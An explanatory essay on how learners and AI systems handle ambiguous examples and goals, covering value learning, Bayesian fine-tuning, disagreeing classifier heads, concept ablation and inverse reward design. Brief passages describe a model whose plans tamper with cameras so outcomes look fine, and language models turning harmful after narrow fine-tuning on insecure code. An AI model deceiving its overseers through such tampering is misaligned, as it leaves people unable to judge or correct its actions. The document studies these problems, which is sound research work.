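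The user's choices are ambiguous in the same way as examples of a word. If someone picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, they may care about price, duration or both. Later choices can show which, but Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often default to a simple rule, such as "everyone wants the cheapest flight."

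The experiment compared two kinds of training. One group of models learned to give the recommendation that a Bayesian assistant would make from the evidence so far, even when it turned out to be wrong. Another group learned to give the flight that the user chose. Early in a conversation, the user's choice depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, while the Bayesian recommendation depends only on what the model has seen. The Bayesian recommendations therefore show more clearly how to use evidence.

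*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied three of these models in more detail, all based on Gemma-2 9B. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. This measure favours the first model, which was trained to imitate that assistant, so the cases where it disagreed are more informative. In those cases, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%.

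Tsvilodub and colleagues then asked whether the trained models had anything like a prior and a posterior inside them, or only behaved as if they did. They fitted simple formulas to predict the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user from each model's internal activity. The formulas worked for both trained models, and better for the one trained on Bayesian guesses, but failed for the original. Changing the activity of the model trained on Bayesian guesses to represent a different belief partly changed its recommendations, so it uses the information at least to some extent. Copying its internal beliefs into the other trained model brought that model closer to the Bayesian assistant, but not all the way. The two kinds of training had therefore produced different beliefs and different ways of acting on them.

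Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn such reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains. The flight task is easier than concept learning in one respect, because it lists the four features that could matter. In ConceptARC, the model first has to identify the relevant feature itself. In puzzles about which shape lies on top of another, 71% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, and few rules mentioned depth.

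## Building learners that notice an ambiguity and resolve it

Someone solving a grid puzzle can ask the designer which of two possible rules is right, but only after noticing that the examples fit both. *Ambiguity identification* means finding how a set of examples leaves the intended concept undecided. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, described it as an open problem for a hypothetical, very capable AI system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value.

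Suppose programmers give the system examples of happy people, labelled good, and of pointless suffering, labelled bad. "Happy people are valuable" fits these labels, but so does "human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable". A system that learned the wrong rule might build huge numbers of smiling animatronic puppets. A single example of a puppet labelled bad would rule out that rule, but the programmers may find the point so obvious that they never think to include one. Soares therefore wanted the system to look for features that might matter but on which it has no data, and to ask about them.

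He worried that the system would ask about the wrong ambiguities. In his illustration, it spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether the human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the labels contain no evidence of this.

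After the paper came out in January 2015, Kaj Sotala, who had written a paper on concept learning, replied that this was one of the field's classic questions. He quoted the passage in *How to Grow a Mind* about three horses and no Clydesdale. Soares agreed and added references to Sotala and to that 2011 article. In his revised text, he suggests studying how people learn concepts from sparse data, or finding some other compact criterion for spotting ambiguities.

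The two problems overlap, but the child in the horse passage settles on a meaning without asking, while Soares wanted a system that asks. A Bayesian learner can do either, because its posterior shows how uncertain it is. After seeing three horses, the child still gives a small probability to "all horses except Clydesdales" and to "all animals", and could ask about them. A learner that keeps only its best hypothesis has no record of other meanings to ask about.

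### The tank story

Writers on this problem often tell a story about a neural network that learned to detect tanks in photographs. It did very well, but then someone noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on a day with different weather from the rest, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The story is probably a legend, or at least much altered. In Soares's version, the tanks were photographed on a cloudy day. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, on the Arbital web page *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, they were photographed in sunshine, and he calls the story an old fable. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a US army network that had to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. Soares and Taylor's group both credit the same 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, yet their details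 differ. Taylor's group also report a first-hand account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to identify insects on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made.

Yudkowsky used the story to distinguish ambiguity identification from asking a person to label borderline cases, as many learning programs do. A network that had learned "bright pictures" might show its user random pixels at medium brightness. The user, unaware of what the network had learned, would answer "not a tank" each time, and the network would learn that only very bright pictures count. Its questions would make the boundary of the wrong concept more precise. A person looking at the training photographs would notice that they could illustrate either tanks or weather, and would ask which was meant.

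Arbital lists several ways a program might notice an ambiguity. It could look for a feature the positive examples share but the learned concept does not use. It could generate random instances of the learned concept and check whether they look different from the real examples. Or it could block the concept it has learned and see whether it can learn another from the same data.

Taylor and colleagues looked for existing techniques that might help learners notice ambiguities. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much brightness matters would automatically become unsure about a tank in unusual light, but someone has to give it that variable. In *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") *learning*, the learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies an item only if they all agree. Otherwise it reports that it does not know, and a person supplies the label.

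If the labels contain no errors, each such label rules out at least one hypothesis. A child who considers only the three meanings of "horse" would therefore need to ask at most twice. A learner that considers every possible set of objects would have to ask about every unlabelled object, because, as the counting argument showed, each one is in exactly half of the remaining sets. KWIK learning also fails if no hypothesis in the space is correct, since the remaining hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer. In 2016, efficient versions existed only for simple hypothesis spaces, such as small finite sets.

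### Information and importance

A learner that could ask several questions needs a way to choose between them. After the child saw the three horses in the earlier example, the posterior probabilities were 0.966 for "all horses", 0.027 for "all horses except Clydesdales" and 0.008 for "all animals". The child can then point to another animal and ask whether it is a "horse".

Information theory measures in *bits* how much an answer is likely to reveal. A yes-or-no question yields one bit if both answers are equally probable, and nothing if the answer is certain. When each hypothesis implies a definite answer, and *p* is the total posterior of those that imply "yes", the expected information is

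$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

The last column of the table shows the average number of mistakes that each question would prevent. Suppose the child has to sort all 100 animals and will go by "all horses" unless an answer changes her mind. She will get two animals wrong if the word excludes Clydesdales and 80 wrong if it covers all animals. Multiplying these numbers by the posteriors gives the values in the column.

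| Animal she asks about | Probability of "yes" | Information | Mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Clydesdale | 0.973 | 0.18 bits | 0.05 |
| A cow | 0.008 | 0.07 bits | 0.6 |
| Another Arabian | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |

The question about the Clydesdale yields more than twice as much information, but the question about the cow prevents more than ten times as many mistakes. The number of bits depends only on how probable each answer is, not on what happens if the learner is wrong. Counting mistakes is also too crude, because some matter more than others. If the word appears on a medicine that is fatal to Clydesdales, mistakes about the two Clydesdales might matter more than mistakes about the 80 other animals.

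Decision theorists define the *value of information* as the expected loss if the learner acts now, minus the expected loss if it acts after hearing the answer. Ranking questions by this measure instead of by expected information can reverse their order in Soares's illustration. A system that is evenly divided about wind would expect to gain one bit from asking about it. If it is already 99% sure that brains matter, it would expect only 0.08 bits from asking about brains, so it would ask about wind first. Ranking by expected reduction in loss would put brains first, provided that the system knows how much worse it would be to fill the world with mindless puppets than to get the wind wrong. But knowing that requires knowing what people value, which the system was supposed to be learning.

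Soares anticipated part of this difficulty, noting that a system with a good model of people might already have enough data to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. If so, the problem is to make it use that knowledge in the right way. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly argued that the obstacle is motivation rather than ability, because a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about an unusual picture. Another commenter answered that a system still learning what a "user" is or "wants" cannot rely on having solved that problem already. A third suggested that easy inferences could guide harder ones, but only if the designers think hard about how far to trust the earliest ones.

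Large language models have weakened the original worry, since they learn from a great deal of text about what matters to people. This knowledge helps a system rank its questions sensibly but does not ensure that the system will act on the ranking.

### When human-like priors would be enough

Sotala's reply suggests a hopeful argument. People usually resolve ambiguous examples in favour of the intended concept. If they do this by combining particular priors and likelihoods, a machine with the same priors and likelihoods should do it too. The argument assumes that the machine's hypothesis space includes the intended concept, that the examples reach the machine in the way it expects, and that human judgement extends to cases people have never met.

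The hypothesis space may be the smallest of these problems, because systems like Kevin Ellis's can consider any concept their language model puts into a sentence. But the intended concept can drop out of the space when the machine's theory of the world changes. Soares imagines a system trained to produce diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then replaces its atomic model of physics with one based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If its concept refers to "atoms" as basic objects, it may no longer find any carbon, although a person would immediately recognize nuclei with six protons as carbon. Human-like priors would help only if they included the ability to recognize an old concept in a new theory.

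A more practical difficulty is that a learner can be wrong about how its examples were chosen. Programmers who label outcomes are in effect teachers, and a learner that expects helpful examples can learn a great deal from a few, which supports the hopeful argument. The size principle even gives the right answer about the puppets. If the concept included them, a large random sample would probably contain some, so their absence is evidence that the concept excludes them. But the programmers left puppets out because they did not think of them, and they will have left out many valuable things for the same reason. A learner that treats every gap as deliberate would make the missing-Clydesdales mistake and exclude those things too.

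The examples a system sees can also change once people start using it. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that learns of a tank detector and disguises its tanks, just as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. Human priors about ordinary photographs do not correct for an opponent who chooses the examples to mislead.

People can judge many unfamiliar cases. Someone who has never considered animatronic puppets can say immediately that they are not happy people, and a machine that predicted this answer would not need to ask. But people can judge wrongly when they cannot see the facts that matter. Taylor and colleagues describe a system trained to put food in a room, using labels from a person, a camera and a set of scales. An object that weighs as much as a sandwich, and looks like one from where the person and the camera are, would get the same labels as a real sandwich,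 so the examples fit both "there is food in the room" and "the labeller thinks there is food in the room".

Asking the person about such an object would not help, because they would give the wrong answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The model may have information about the tampering that would change people's verdict on the plan, so Christiano et al. ask how to train it to report that information. Matching human judgement would not be enough, because the model would have to give people the facts they need to judge well.

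### Training classifiers to disagree

An ordinary neural network learns a single hypothesis. Training several copies does not reliably produce different hypotheses, because simplicity bias can lead them all to the same feature. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained one network to find several hypotheses. Their running example is a set of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

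1. The network has two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of shared ones. Each head learns to label the training pictures correctly.
2. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the setting in which people will use it, including some cows on sand. Training makes the heads' answers to these pictures as independent of one another as possible.
3. The program picks out the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them.
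4. The program keeps the head that got the most of these right.

In symbols, training minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ stands for the answers of head *i*. The first term is the error on the labelled pictures. The quantity *I* is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, meaning how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. The last term discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label, and the two λs set how much weight each addition gets.

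Independence between the heads' answers is a better target than disagreement. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another and simply give the opposite answer on every new picture. If the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, a head that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background will agree on exactly half of them, and neither head's answer will help to predict the other's.

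In one test with pictures of birds, the labelled pictures showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. An ordinary pair of networks got 34.8% right on the combination of bird and background that they handled worst. Using a person's labels to choose between the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. Lee and colleagues' method reached 82.4%. It did better with four labels from the new setting than two rival methods did with 128.

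The results were less impressive when the misleading feature was only partly reliable. On CelebA, the earlier test with blonde hair and gender, the method got 55.0% accuracy on the worst combination. Another method, JTT, got 81.1%, but only when researchers adjusted its settings using labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, JTT got 40.6%.

A few informative examples can resolve an ambiguity, as when a few levels with a moved coin corrected the CoinRun agent. Disagreeing heads help by finding examples worth labelling, so nobody has to guess the misleading feature beforehand. But the unlabelled pictures must already include some that show the intended feature without the coincidental one, or the reverse. If none of them shows a cow on sand, nothing in training pushes the heads to disagree about one. Soares's puppets would pose the same problem, because they would be missing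 from both the labelled and the unlabelled data.

### Removing a concept during training

Sometimes engineers have already identified the coincidental concept and want a model to learn something else from the same data. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* for this purpose. It resembles Yudkowsky's idea of blocking a concept to see what else a system can learn.

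The method relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, which one can think of as a long list of numbers, *x*. Researchers first look for a direction *v*, of length 1, that corresponds to the unwanted concept. While the network trains on the new data, they subtract the part of its activity that lies in that direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

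Training then can't reduce the error by relying more on *v*, so it has to fit the examples another way. In the earlier classifier for red squares and blue circles, removing the colour input would leave the equation $w_s = 1$, so the classifier would have to learn shape.

Casademunt and her colleagues applied this method to language models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. It reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data, and the models still performed well on the narrow task. Unlike the method with disagreeing heads, it needs no examples that separate the concepts. But researchers have to recognize the unwanted concept inside the network, so the method only resolves an ambiguity that somebody has already noticed. It would also fail if the network stored the concept in several places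 and the researchers found only some of them.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

A programmer can leave a goal ambiguous even when she writes it as a formula. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for these kinds of terrain and tests it only on them. If the robot then encounters lava, her formula gives the lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight into the lava.

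Their solution is to treat the written reward, or *proxy*, as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the amounts of grass, dirt and so on that a robot following the proxy would typically encounter in the training environment. The likelihood is then

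$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde{\phi}}$$

where β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Because there is no lava in the training environment, the amount of lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and the true weight for lava is multiplied by zero. Alice's proxy therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and its beliefs about lava stay as they were in the prior. The robot has found a respect in which its instructions are ambiguous by considering where they came from, much as a learner can discount a sample that had no chance of including Clydesdales.

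A robot that is uncertain about the lava's value may still cross it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one patch of lava, while a detour takes nine steps and avoids it. The lava is worth 0 on average, so the direct route scores −5 on average and the detour scores −9. A robot that maximizes its average score therefore takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could score −15, while the detour always scores −9, so this robot takes the detour.

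One test of the method used a simulated grid. The training map had only dirt and grass around the targets, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, so many reward functions fitted the training data equally well, whichever sensor they relied on. At test time, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot that used the method went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

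The method also avoided lava when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both the method and the literal approach did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every patch as dirt, grass or target. A literal robot could head for lava that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to explain behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted, and also work out how uncertain that explanation was. All the designers were simulated, so the tests do not show whether real people write proxies the way the likelihood assumes.

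A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, so it would go around a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed. They also note that the method cannot work well unless the hypothesis space includes something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot had to judge terrain by a weighted sum of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wants.

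*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the same gap between the written goal, or proxy, and the intended one. It treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and too complex to write down exactly. It also assumes that the proxy gives no information about the environment the agent will face beyond what the true reward gives. Alice's proxy fits this assumption because she wrote it without knowing there would be lava.

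### Practice with ambiguous tasks

For a language model, the ambiguity is often about which task the examples illustrate. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test in which every sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, so if its label is X, the rule could concern either. The test has six such features, grouped in three pairs.

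In one experiment, people and models saw one example of each label and then had to label a third sentence. The instructions either named the feature that determined the label or left it blank. When it was left blank, the two examples did not show which feature mattered, and people were right about half the time. But they were right every time when the feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", apparently because they found negation so noticeable that they assumed it determined the label. This inductive bias helped only because negation was the intended feature. When the instructions named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did nearly as well.

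In another experiment by Tamkin and colleagues, people and models saw up to 20 examples and guessed each label before learning the right answer. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of showing which feature determines the label. The chance that *n* examples still leave the rule undecided is therefore $1/2^{n-1}$, or about 6% after five. People and models all did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples single out one feature and is always right afterwards. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, who may have become tired or distracted.

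That model, text-davinci-002, had received extra training on human feedback, and an older model of similar size, davinci, did much worse. To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained davinci on just 272 sets of examples from four of the tasks, each set with two competing features. On the other two tasks, it then did as well as text-davinci-002, and apparently better over the first eight examples. A control version trained on similar sets in which only one feature varied did not improve.

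The comparison is good evidence that practice with ambiguity itself caused the improvement. The skill also carried over to features the model had not practised on, although the new tasks had the same format and only two candidate rules. These models are now obsolete, but Qiu and colleagues' 2025 experiment with flight recommendations supports the same conclusion. More capable models still have the problem, since o3 gave unintended rules for many ConceptARC puzzles, where the possible rules are far more varied.

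### Choosing a question by its possible answers

None of these models had the option of asking. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all the stated requirements but are not what the user wants. Their method chooses a question in five steps:

1. The language model writes a number of different solutions that meet the requirements so far.
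2. It writes several questions it could ask the user.
3. For each question, the program works out the answer that each solution would imply.
4. It scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions, using the same measure of information as in the horse example.
5. It asks the user the question with the highest score and adds the answer to the requirements.

A yes-or-no question that divides 20 candidate solutions ten to ten scores one bit, while one that divides them 19 to one scores 0.29 bits. The rationale for the method is that language models' training text contains many solutions but few good clarifying questions, so the method uses the models' skill at producing solutions to make up for their weakness at asking questions.

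The researchers first tested it on a guessing game, in which the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and another language model answered them. Scoring five questions against 20 candidate animals led to better guesses than asking the model for a good question or having it choose the best of five itself. The advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are old, so the method may help current ones less.

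The method normally gives all the candidate animals equal weight. When Kobalczyk and colleagues instead weighted each animal by the probability the language model assigned to it, the guesses became clearly worse. They conclude that these probabilities were biased towards the wrong animals. A prior helps only if it resembles the intentions of the person who set the task.

They also applied the method to programming, where each question is a test case. The user either says whether a certain input should give a certain output, or supplies the correct output. A computer can run each candidate program to see what it does, so step 3 involves almost no guesswork. After four questions on each of 48 tasks, the models wrote correct programs more often than when they had made up the test cases without comparing candidate programs. Asking for the correct output was more informative than asking for a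 yes or no, but it requires more effort from the user.

The method can only find ambiguities on which the model's candidate solutions differ. Asking for a "diverse and representative" list helped, especially when the list was short, but if all 20 candidates share an unstated assumption, no question about it will score above zero. The score accounts for the burden of asking a question but not for the harm of misunderstanding the user. Given Soares's training examples, the method would ask about wind before brains if wind happened to divide the candidates more evenly. The method also doesn't specify how a system should decide that a task is ambiguous, or when it has asked enough questions.
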